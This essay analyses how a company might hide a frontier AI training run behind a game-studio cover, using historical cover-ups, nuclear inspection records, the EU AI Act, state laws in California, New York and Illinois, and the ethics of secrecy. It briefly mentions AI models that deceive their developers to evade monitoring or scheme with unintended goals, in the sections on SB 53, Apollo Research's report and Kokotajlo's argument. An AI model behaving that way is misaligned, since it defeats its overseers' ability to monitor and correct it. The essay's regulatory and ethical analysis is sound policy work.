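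Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group that had expected American diesels to be clean. Their results, published in 2014, showed that the two Volkswagens among the three cars polluted far more than they should have. Volkswagen offered technical excuses for over a year, and admitted the truth only when regulators threatened not to approve its next models. The Environmental Protection Agency's notice of September 2015 covered about 482,000 cars, and Volkswagen then said about 11 million worldwide had the software.

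Uber's Greyball tool worked similarly. In some cities where Uber's service was unlawful or disputed, officials ordered rides to catch its drivers. From 2014 Uber used Greyball to mark accounts it believed belonged to officials, and its app then showed those users cars that didn't exist or no available cars. The New York Times revealed the tool in March 2017, using documents and information from current and former employees. Portland's transportation bureau later found that Uber had turned down 29 ride requests from its enforcement officers during two weeks of December 2014.

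Volkswagen and Uber could deceive regulators because they could tell when a regulator was checking. The road measurements exposed Volkswagen because its software didn't treat them as a test. An inspection of the game company on an agreed date has much the same weakness as the laboratory test.

Google's Dragonfly was a plan for a censored search service in China. Work began in 2017, and only a few hundred of the company's 88,000 employees knew about it when the news site The Intercept published leaked details in August 2018. About 1,400 employees then signed a letter demanding more openness, and Google told a Senate committee in July 2019 that it had ended the project. Google mostly relied on silence and restricted access, and it doesn't appear to have invented a false product as cover. Of the six cases, Dragonfly looks most like a hidden AGI team in that a small group of software engineers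 worked on it inside a large company with plenty of its own computers.

### What exposed them

| Project | Cover | Who was deceived | Who knew | How long it held | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Bland budget headings and a refusal to explain | The public and most of Congress | A small core knew the whole plan | About 3 years | An official announcement, though Soviet spies already knew |
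| Glomar Explorer | Commercial seabed mining | The Soviet Union, the press and some of the ship's designers | Cleared officials, contractors and crew | Just over 4 years | A burglary, police talk and reporters |
| Biopreparat | Civilian drug and vaccine research | Other parties to the treaty and some recruits | An unknown share of 32,000 staff | About 16 years | A defector |
| Volkswagen | Cars that passed official tests | Regulators and customers | Some engineers and managers | About 7 years | Independent measurements on the road |
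| Greyball | An app that looked normal | Local enforcement officers | Dozens of employees | About 3 years | Employees who talked to a newspaper |
| Dragonfly | None beyond silence | The public and most employees | A few hundred employees | Just over a year | A leak from inside |

People with inside knowledge exposed Biopreparat, Greyball and Dragonfly, and revealed the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. A measurement that Volkswagen didn't control exposed the company's deception. The Glomar Explorer is harder to classify because the memo came from inside, but nobody inside meant to release it.

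Routine filings exposed none of the six projects, unsurprisingly, because the people hiding a project also write its filings. Volkswagen's certificates were false. Russia's 1992 declaration under the biological weapons treaty was "incomplete and misleading in certain areas", according to a US arms control agency that Alibek quotes. But a filing can be useful because it commits a company to a definite claim. The road measurements damaged Volkswagen so badly partly because the company had certified that its cars met a numerical limit.

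The number of people who know a secret is a poor guide to how long it will last. Biopreparat had thousands of staff and stayed secret for 16 years, while Dragonfly had a few hundred and stayed secret for little more than one. The personal risk of talking probably mattered more. A Soviet scientist had to escape the country to talk, whereas a Google employee could contact a reporter and might only lose a job. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of this risk from that of other differences, such as how strongly the staff objected to the work.

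The longest-lasting covers had something real behind them. Biopreparat did civilian research, Volkswagen's cars worked well, and the Glomar Explorer was a real ship that looked rather like an oil-drilling vessel. A cover can also become partly true later. The historian Norman Polmar, quoted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, says the CIA's cover story for the ship encouraged further investigation of seabed mining.

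The game company has a real product, which helps it, but it lacks the other advantage the CIA wanted. Many companies make games, so an outsider can compare its 100,000 advanced chips with the computers other game companies own. A company would be easier to believe if its product were so new that nobody knew how much computing it needed.

### The record of nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspections provide a different kind of evidence, because the inspectors were looking for concealment from the start. Almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to make them. Each must declare what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then measure the material, check the layout of the buildings and monitor the sites with surveillance equipment.

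Nuclear inspections have worked well at the sites that governments declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the older inspection rules concentrated on these sites, and that inspectors repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a weapon while under inspection. In every known case, outsiders discovered the programme or the government abandoned it before it produced a weapon, but that was partly luck.

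After Iraq, governments strengthened the rules. Countries that accept an agreement called an Additional Protocol must declare more, and inspectors can investigate a suspicious site with less political difficulty. Inspectors still depend heavily on national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites, to tell them where to look. Baker finds no known major failure under the strongest versions of nuclear inspection, though a secret site that nobody ever found wouldn't be counted as a known failure.

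The distinction between declared and undeclared sites is also useful for AGI. The Omegas' data centres, owned by unconnected shell companies, would be undeclared sites, which inspectors are worst at finding. The game company has one large, publicly known cluster and lies about what it uses the chips for. This is closer to a country diverting uranium from a declared power plant, which inspectors are best at catching.

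The comparison is encouraging only if somebody has the right to inspect the game company, which so far hasn't declared anything to anyone. Uranium is also unusually easy to track because it is fairly rare and gives off radiation, as Baker notes. A chip that has spent three months training a secret model looks the same as one that has run a game. We can't tell from the nuclear record whether inspectors could distinguish the two by other means, because that depends on the technical details of chips and data centres.

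### How far the cases carry over

States backed the Manhattan Project, the Glomar Explorer and Biopreparat. Their managers could classify documents, draw on public money and appeal to patriotism, and the Soviet government could also stop its scientists from leaving. A private company can do little of this, so these projects probably make long concealment look easier than it would be for the game company. They would be much more relevant if Kokotajlo is right that a company would share the secret with the White House.

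Of the three, the Glomar Explorer is the closest match, since a private owner served as its public face and its conspicuous hardware needed an explanation. The Manhattan Project needed 130,000 workers, while the hidden team at the game company is small, so it is a better guide to how legislators and spies behave than to how many people a secret AGI project would involve. Biopreparat mainly shows how useful a dual-purpose science can be for hiding a project, and AI research is at least as easy to put to two purposes as microbiology.

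Volkswagen and Uber had to hide only a few pieces of software, which required no visible extra staff or equipment, so their secrets should have been easier to keep than an AGI project's. Dragonfly involved more people, but it was still tiny compared with a project that runs 100,000 chips for three months.

The sample of six projects is also biased, because historians can study only projects that somebody exposed or announced. If ten companies had hidden projects and three got caught, the published record would contain only those three, and concealment would seem always to fail. We therefore can't estimate from these cases what share of covers succeed. They do show some of the ways covers fail, and that a very large organisation has kept one going for 16 years.

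The bias matters less for a company that needs secrecy only briefly. The AI Futures Project expects the first AGI to stay secret for some months, and even Dragonfly, the shortest-lived of the six, stayed secret for more than a year at a company whose employees were free to talk. A company that had to hide its work through several years and several training runs would need to keep its secret better than Google or Uber did, and it would have much more to explain.

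## Which laws would a hidden AGI project break?

The game company has not declared its hidden project to anyone. Whether this is illegal depends on where the company trains the model, how much it earns and whether anyone outside the company ever uses the model. Suppose it trains the hidden model in California, sells its game in Europe and across the United States, earns $10 billion a year and belongs to one private owner.

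At the rate assumed earlier, the 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second. They would pass the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in just under three days, and the 10^26 threshold that California, New York and Illinois use in about 29 days. By the end of the 90 days, the training run would have reached about thirty times the European threshold and three times the states' threshold.

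If the company simply kept quiet, it would probably not break European law, but it would break California law. California's fines are tiny compared with the cost of the chips. The penalties that could frighten the company's leaders, including prison, come from older laws against lying to federal officials and investors.

### Europe regulates models that reach the market

The EU's AI Act has its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes any such model has if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The model's provider must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect its weights. The provider must also notify the European Commission, which enforces these rules. The European Commission's *Article 52*, which includes amendments up to July 2026, allows two weeks for this notification, starting when the model meets the threshold or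 the provider learns that it will.

A developer may therefore have to give notice before training ends. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, training takes a lot of planning and developers allocate the computing in advance. The hidden team knows when it reserves the chips that its training run will use far more than 10^25 operations. If the model is headed for the market, the two weeks for giving notice would start then.

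On the Act's plain wording, the game company doesn't have to notify the European Commission if it keeps the hidden model internal, however large the training run. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, set out on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A provider is someone who develops a model and places it on the market, and the Commission explains in its guidance that the rules cover providers who do this in the EU, wherever they are based. The company sells its game in Europe but doesn't supply the hidden model to anyone.

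Recital 97, also in the preamble, says that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. An official could use that sentence to argue that the company must report a 3 × 10^26 FLOP model even if it only uses the model internally. The company's lawyers would reply that a recital can help to interpret the articles but can't add a duty to them, and that the duties in the articles depend on the model reaching the market.

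The lawyers seem to have the better argument as long as the model only does research. Their case would be weaker if the model wrote the game's code, because that work is arguably essential to a product. It would mostly fail if the model voiced the game's characters, because under Recital 97 a model built into a company's own marketed system also counts as being on the market.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the game company, 3% would be $300 million. The Commission can impose the same fine for misleading answers to a request for information. It may also designate a systemic-risk model that nobody reported if it becomes aware of it, according to ai-act-law.eu's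 *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*.

However, these powers apply only to providers, so an official who suspects the game company must first have grounds to say that it put the model on the market. The best evidence of this is likely to be in the documents the official wants to request.

### California's duties begin with training

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to use that much compute. The game company therefore becomes a frontier developer on the first day of the run, four weeks before its chips pass the threshold, whether or not it plans to release anything.

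Most of the duties fall on *large* frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of any company under the same control, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The game company easily qualifies, so it must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime, such as a cyberattack, without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

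The framework has to cover internal use. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use.

So silence becomes an offence here, although it is lawful when nobody is entitled to an answer. OpenAI can publish a framework without naming any particular unreleased model, but if the game company published one, it would reveal that it has a frontier model or is training one.

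The penalties for breaking the law are small. A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. If a court counted a missing framework and four missing summaries as five violations, the maximum for a year would be $5 million, about a sixth of 1% of the chips' $3 billion cost. The count may be lower, because the company owes a summary of "any assessment" and can argue that it has nothing to summarise if it has never assessed the risk.

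SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks, either. "Our chips run our game" is probably outside the ban, because it isn't about catastrophic risk. "None of our AI could cause a catastrophe" is much more likely to violate it. The ban doesn't cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but the leaders of a disguised project would find it hard to claim good faith.

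A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the hidden model did this, the company would have to either report a model it claims not to have or commit another violation.

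SB 53 gives no official the power to inspect a data centre. Enforcement will have to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions, according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Insiders and reporters exposed several of the earlier covers, but usually only after years, whereas the hidden run takes three months.

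### New York and Illinois require registration

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law and most of the same duties, but it allows only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. It also has a registration requirement, under which a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement.

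The statement gives the company's names, offices and contacts and, if the company is privately held, everyone who owns at least 5% of it. The Act doesn't require the company to describe any model, report how many chips it has or explain what they are used for. But the state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, and appearing on it would ruin the game company's cover.

If the company doesn't file, the state can fine it $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, which comes to $365,000 a year. The clause refers to "a large frontier model", a term the Act never defines, so the company could contest the fine on that ground. If a large developer fails to publish a required document, misleads people about catastrophic risk or doesn't report an incident, the attorney general can separately seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Paypers' *New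 York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state may act against companies that fail to register, but that a spokesperson declined to explain how.

The state's latest steps concern enforcement. It opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026, and members of the public will be able to report suspected incidents, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A week later the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Current guidance gives companies 30 days after each calendar quarter to file their summaries of internal risk, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's governor signed another AI law in October 2026, but it protects minors who use chatbots and is irrelevant to a model that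 nobody outside the company can use.

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside checks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to register from 2027. From 2028, they must publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they are complying. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent.

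The auditor must not have a financial interest in the company, and the company must not tie payment to the result. The company must give the auditor all the materials reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on the company's premises without taking notes. It must then publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

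An audit like this could make it harder for a known developer to hide a second, more powerful model, because the auditor also examines the company's internal controls and how it handles internal use. But the auditor checks compliance with the Act and has no general mandate to search for undeclared models. The game company wouldn't hire an auditor, since that would mean admitting it is a frontier developer. Not hiring one would risk a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

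### Projects that escape the state laws

A company with little revenue could avoid most of these duties without hiding anything. Suppose a start-up raises $3 billion from investors who don't control it, buys the same 100,000 chips and sells nothing. When it begins the same training run, it becomes a frontier developer but not a large one, so it doesn't have to publish a framework, summarise its internal risks, register in New York or hire an auditor in Illinois.

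Revenue is a poor sign of resources for a company funded by investors rather than sales. For example, Safe Superintelligence, a company co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion in 2024 while saying openly that its first product would be a safe superintelligence.

The only public report that all frontier developers must make about a model is due when they supply it to someone else, so the start-up avoids it if it also never releases its model. The start-up must still report critical incidents and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large developers. California's SB 53 therefore provides no fine for the start-up, though the state's Attorney General might try a more general law, such as the one on unfair competition.

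The California Legislature chose this limit deliberately. It wrote in the bill's findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also wrote that such companies might one day pose significant catastrophic risks, and that the state might then need more legislation. The findings don't mention companies that are small by revenue but at the frontier.

New York's RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and Illinois's registration rule has a similar limit. If the game company moved its hidden team and data centre to a state without such a law, selling the game in New York wouldn't bring the model under the Act, because players never use the model.

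The state laws may not survive in their present form. An executive order of December 2025 directed the US Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### The federal order that would have covered the chips

For a little over a year, the federal government had a rule better suited to this problem. In October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to report on their training, who held the weights, and the results of safety tests. The order applied from development onwards, so a company couldn't avoid it by not releasing the model.

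A second duty required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until officials set another definition, a large cluster meant machines in one data centre, joined by fast networking, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second for training AI. The game company's 100,000 chips, at 10^15 operations a second each, come to exactly 10^20. On that round figure, the company would have had to report the cluster even if the chips had only ever run a game.

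A legal duty is harder to evade if it applies to owning a large computing cluster rather than to training a frontier model. A duty that depends on training works only if the company is honest about what its computers are doing, which is what it wants to hide. Chips and buildings are harder to deny, and an official who knew about the cluster could at least ask why a game studio needed it.

The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but didn't finalize it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The federal vetting of new models before release and the White House accord, both described earlier, are voluntary.

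### Lying to a federal official

Even if a company has no duty to report an AGI project, it may not lie when a federal official asks about it. Under section 1001 of the federal criminal code, it is a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction, even when not under oath. An individual can go to prison for up to five years, and the company can be fined heavily.

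Suppose an official who enforces controls on chip exports asks the game company whether it trains general-purpose models. A manager who falsely answers "no" risks prison, because the Supreme Court held in *Brogan v. United States* (1998) that even a simple false denial can be a crime. A manager who declines to answer usually commits no crime, unless the official has a subpoena or another legal power to compel a reply, but the refusal will probably make the official more suspicious.

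A half-truth is harder to prosecute than a lie. Section 1001 also covers concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", but courts have generally required a legal duty to disclose the fact. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a similar law on false statements that affect banks. A man had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans, and after the bank failed he said that he had borrowed $110,000, the amount of the first loan. The court held that a statement that is misleading but not false doesn't break that law. A manager who said "our chips run our game" would rely on this ruling, but it doesn't settle the matter, because section 1001 is worded differently and more broadly.

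Section 1001 doesn't normally cover statements to state officials, but states have their own laws against false statements. In New York, filing a document with a public office can be a felony if the filer knows it contains false information and intends to defraud the state. A false registration could therefore bring a much heavier penalty than $1,000 a day.

### Misleading investors

Securities law treats half-truths more strictly. The main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), bans false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also bans leaving out a material fact when the omission makes what the company did say misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and a secret project using $3 billion of chips would surely meet that test.

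The Supreme Court explained the limits of the second ban in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary ran storage terminals, and much of its business was in a high-sulphur fuel oil. The United Nations shipping agency had adopted a sulphur limit that would greatly reduce demand for the fuel from 2020, but Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its public documents. When Macquarie announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its share price fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, sued, arguing that SEC rules had required Macquarie to discuss known trends likely to affect its business, and that its silence was therefore fraud.

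The court unanimously disagreed. It held that pure silence can't support a claim under this part of Rule 10b-5, even when another rule required the company to speak. The silence has to make something the company did say misleading. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared pure silence to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them that he had dessert.

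On this reasoning, a company that never discusses its computers has a good defence against a private suit under this part of the rule, and declining to comment usually counts as silence. A company lacks that defence if its annual report says "our data centres support our games" while a quarter of the chips are training a secret model. Even after the ruling, the SEC can act against a listed company that omits required information, and investors who buy in a public offering can sue under a different law if the offering documents leave out a required fact.

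Anthropic's shares were trading publicly by November 2026, according to IBTimes UK, so it now faces these rules as a listed company. Fraud rules already covered its private share sales, but it must now also publish regular financial reports and discuss trends and risks that could affect its results. It has to discuss its spending on computers every quarter, and each explanation could become a half-truth. It still doesn't have to announce every unreleased model, but if an internal model's success or failure were likely to change its results substantially, its lawyers would find it hard to leave the subject out.

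Companies can also owe much more under the securities laws than under the state AI laws. Shareholders can seek damages for their losses, and even a small fall in the share price of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars costs them billions. Individuals who wilfully break the securities laws can go to prison for up to 20 years.

The game company avoids nearly all of this because its one private owner already knows about the project and nobody else is buying shares. It could still commit securities fraud if it paid misled employees partly in shares, or sold a stake to someone who thought they were investing in a game.

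### What trade secret law protects

The company would probably defend its silence by calling the project a trade secret. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a trade secret is information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret and that is valuable because others don't know it. The hidden model's weights and training methods would qualify. The company could sue a rival that stole them, or a former employee who took them to a new job.

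But this mainly protects against theft. It doesn't entitle the company to skip a filing that another law requires, or to lie in one. The three state laws let a developer redact trade secrets from what it publishes, along with details that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must then describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can therefore usually see that the company has withheld something, which suits OpenAI much better than a company trying to hide that its project exists.

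The states also exempt the summaries of internal risk from public records laws and limit which officials may read them. This protects the companies' secrets, but it prevents a journalist or rival engineer who knows something about a company's computers from comparing that knowledge with what the company told the state.

### Proposals to cover internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report led by researchers at Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, was published in April 2025, before any of these state laws had passed. It reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed American and European legal texts and found that most could be read to cover internal deployment, because "deploy" could mean more than releasing a model to the public. A few mentioned internal use explicitly.

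California then chose a narrower meaning. Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, so use by its own staff doesn't count. The law covers internal use through the framework and the quarterly summaries instead. New York and Illinois took the same approach. Legislators in all three states thus accepted part of the argument for the broad meaning without adopting it.

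The report's own proposals are for companies. It recommends that they extend their safety policies to internal models and, before staff start using a model, test it for *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend. It also recommends that they decide who may use the most capable systems and for what, set up a team to supervise internal use and a board to oversee the decisions, and prepare emergency plans with governments.

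The proposal most relevant to concealment is targeted transparency. Before using a highly capable model internally, a company would write a document describing the model's abilities, test results and safeguards, and share it with cleared employees and the relevant government agencies. The report suggests that governments could offer incentives in return, such as access to energy or better security. These might appeal to a developer that wants help against foreign hackers, but they would do little to attract the game company, because accepting them would expose its hidden project.

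The report draws precedents from other dangerous industries, especially those that handle pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides. American rules on pathogens, for example, require a laboratory to register with the federal government before it may possess certain agents, including anthrax, even if it never intends to let them leave the building. Under the same principle, anyone who had a sufficiently capable AI model, or the chips to train one, would have legal duties. The 2023 order came close to applying this principle.

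Opponents of such rules worry about secrets and paperwork. The risk to secrets is real, since spies would want a government file on unreleased models, and the companies' own security is already doubtful. Short confidential summaries reduce the risk but give officials less information. A rule that required companies to report only the number and location of their chips would reveal little about their methods and still show officials that the game company is unusual.

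The objection that these laws are a burden is stronger for some companies than for others. Business groups resisted even SB 53. An analysis by the California Assembly (2025) lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations as opposed unless the bill was amended, with the caveat that some of these positions may predate late changes to the bill. Three sets of deadlines and forms are a nuisance for a company that operates in all three states, but one that can spend $3 billion on chips can afford lawyers to handle them. The objection is much fairer from a small firm well behind the frontier, which a compute threshold already exempts.

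By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions. One factor it must consider is whether someone other than the developer can verify that a company is covered. If it takes that factor seriously, it will have to consider definitions based on things outsiders can observe, such as chips, and re-examine the revenue threshold.

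### Three versions of the game company

The table assumes a company with more than $500 million in revenue that trains the hidden model in California and never releases it. The duties in New York and Illinois apply only if the company also develops or runs the model there.

| What the company does | Duties that apply | Maximum penalty | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Silent:** publishes nothing and declines to comment | California: framework, summaries of internal risk and incident reports. New York and Illinois: similar duties and registration, with audits in Illinois from 2028. EU: probably none | California: $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois: $1 million, then $3 million per violation, and $1,000 a day for not registering | A company with $500 million or less in revenue escapes nearly all of these duties and all of these fines. No federal law requires a report |
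| **Misleading:** says truthfully that its chips run its game, and leaves out the rest | All of the above, the state bans on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and Rule 10b-5 if anyone is buying or selling its securities | The state fines above. For securities fraud, damages to investors and up to 20 years in prison for individuals | A remark about chips may not count as a statement about catastrophic risk, and a single owner has no outside investors to mislead |
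| **Lying in a filing:** tells an official in writing that it trains no general-purpose models | All of the above, section 1001 if the official is federal, and state laws on false filings | Up to five years in prison under section 1001. New York and Illinois: $1,000 a day until the company corrects a false registration. EU: 3% of turnover or €15 million, if the company counts as a provider | An official must first ask the question or require the filing, and then find out that the answer is false |

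## Is it wrong to deceive regulators and the public about building AGI?

Even where the law lets a company keep quiet about an AGI project, regulators and the public may have a moral claim to know about it. AI companies have good reasons to keep some technical details private, but few of those reasons justify hiding the project's existence from every official, and hardly any justify a cover story.

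### Silence, half-truths and lies

In *Secrets*, her 1982 book on the ethics of concealment, the philosopher Sissela Bok holds that lying is wrong unless something justifies it, but she makes no such presumption against secrecy. Lee, in *Bok*, quotes her as defining keeping a secret as intentionally blocking information, or evidence of it, from reaching someone. Bok thinks people need some power to do this to protect their identity, plans, actions and property. Lee quotes her as saying that without any such power, they "could not remain either sane or free".

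Trade secrets seem acceptable partly because companies, like people, have plans and property. But Bok's presumption in favour of control covers only personal matters, and a company has no private life. A plan to build a machine that matches the best humans at every cognitive task is hardly a personal matter. Even for personal matters, Bok supports only partial control, because a secret can injure people who have claims of their own.

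In *Secrets vs. Lies*, Mahon thinks Bok is too lenient about secrets. He ranks ways of dealing with people by how much information each one shares, from candour, through reticence and secrecy, to deception and lying. He argues that every secret may need a justification, although a weak one might be enough, and that a lie needs a stronger one. The disagreement makes little difference to whether an AGI project may be hidden, because a secret that may endanger other people needs a good defence on either view.

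Philosophers disagree more sharply about half-truths. In a standard example, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday, when he was fine, but knows that he was killed soon afterwards. Saying "He's fine" would be a lie, while "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" is true but leaves her with the same false belief. Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that the misleading answer is no better than the lie, all else being equal, and that someone who feels they have to deceive might usually just as well lie. *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* contrasts her view with that of Seana Shiffrin, who holds that lying is wrong in a way of its own. Jonathan Webber thinks we should treat liars more harshly than people who mislead, because a lie does more damage to the speaker's credibility, according to an interview quoted in Ordinary Philosophy's *On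 Jonathan Webber's Discussion on Deception With Words*.

Suppose an inspector visits the game company and a manager says "our chips run our game". Saul's view seems right here, because the manager chose those words to stop the inspector's questions, and the inspector leaves with the same false belief a lie would have produced. The half-truth does let an alert inspector ask what else the chips run. But the manager must then tell the truth, refuse to answer or lie, and a company that wants to keep its cover for years must be ready to lie. Even if Shiffrin and Webber are right about lying in general, their arguments may not help the company much.

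It matters more whether outsiders know that they are missing something. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) takes up the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele's distinction between shallow and deep secrets. If an employee knows that her boss held a meeting about her performance but not what anyone said, the contents are a shallow secret. If she has no idea that the meeting took place, they are a deep secret. Scheppele considers deep secrets presumptively unjust because people can't look for information, or decide not to, when they have no reason to think it exists.

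Pozen treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree. It depends on how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. OpenAI's unreleased models are a fairly shallow secret, since people assume it has some. The game company's model is a very deep secret, and the cover is meant to keep it that way.

Deep secrets aren't always wrong. Pozen gives the example of a surprise birthday party, where the guest of honour is normally glad afterwards that it was kept secret. The leaders of a hidden AGI project can't assume that everyone else will be glad they hid it.

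### Is a cover story just a bluff?

The best-known defence of deception in business is Albert Carr's article "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?", which the Harvard Business Review published in 1968. *Albert Carr on Business Ethics* quotes his main claim, that most bluffing in business is game strategy, like bluffing in poker, "which does not reflect on the morality of the bluffer". A poker player who bluffs wrongs nobody, because everyone in the game expects bluffing.

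According to the outline *Albert Carr "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, Carr argues that breaking ordinary moral rules in business is legitimate because people routinely do it, many of them see nothing wrong with it, and anyone who refused would be at a serious disadvantage. Those reasons aren't enough, because a practice can be common and profitable and still be wrong. Carr's argument therefore also depends on his comparison of business to poker, which, as Theology of Work points out, assumes that everyone knows the rules of the game.

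Rival companies come fairly close to meeting this condition. They compete by choice, know that competitors exaggerate and conceal, and discount each other's claims. If the game company told a rival studio that its chips were only for character dialogue, Carr could reasonably call that a bluff.

Carr's own analogy, however, counts against lying to a regulator. A regulator isn't trying to win the company's money and hasn't agreed to be deceived. If business is a game, the regulator is closer to a referee, and the ban on lying to federal officials is one of the rules. Poker players may bluff one another about their cards, but they may not lie to the casino about bringing extra ones.

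Expecting to be lied to isn't the same as agreeing to it, just as a shopkeeper who installs a burglar alarm hasn't consented to burglary. This distinction matters because a defender of Carr could argue that city inspectors posed as ordinary passengers, so perhaps Uber's Greyball tool was only a bluff in return. The inspectors were also enforcing rules made for other people's benefit, while Uber deceived them for its own.

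The analogy fits the public even less well. Poker players know the stakes and can leave the table, but people who have never heard of the hidden project may share in its losses without having agreed to the risk.

### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Bok and Carr ask what is wrong with deceiving someone. Daniel Kokotajlo's essay for the AI Futures Project is mainly about what could happen if a company trains AGI in secret, whether or not it tells any lies. His argument runs roughly as follows:

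1. A company may well train AGI before the end of this decade, and could keep it secret for at least some months.
2. During that time, only a few dozen people would be responsible for making the system safe and finding out whether it was. A similarly small group of company leaders and selected federal officials would decide which warnings to act on.
3. So small a group, working in a hurry, would probably end up trusting a system that has goals nobody intended.
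4. If the system did turn out to be safe, the same small group would have unprecedented power over everyone else.
5. Training AGI in secret is therefore dangerous to other people, whether or not the safety work succeeds.

The numbers in the second step are his prediction, and he offers little evidence for them beyond the ordinary incentives to restrict access. They look low for a company like OpenAI if it gives outside evaluators continuing access. They fit the game company much better, because everyone it adds to the safety work learns the secret.

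Kokotajlo lists some decisions the group would face, such as whether the AI should obey the company or the government if the two disagree, and whether the company should redesign the system so that people can monitor its reasoning, if this would take a long time and make the system less capable. He compares these decisions with a moment in the Manhattan Project when some physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They did calculations, argued and concluded that the test was safe. He expects the AGI project's arguments to have similar stakes but to involve more speculation and fewer calculations.

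It isn't obvious that more people would get these decisions right. Kokotajlo expects a small group to fail because the science is immature. SpaceX engineers can simulate a rocket in detail using well-understood physics, but their early rockets still blew up. AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a system will acquire in training, and they can't reliably check afterwards which goals it has. He also gives rough percentages for how the system might turn out, but they add up to 95% and include two categories he never defines, so they deserve little weight.

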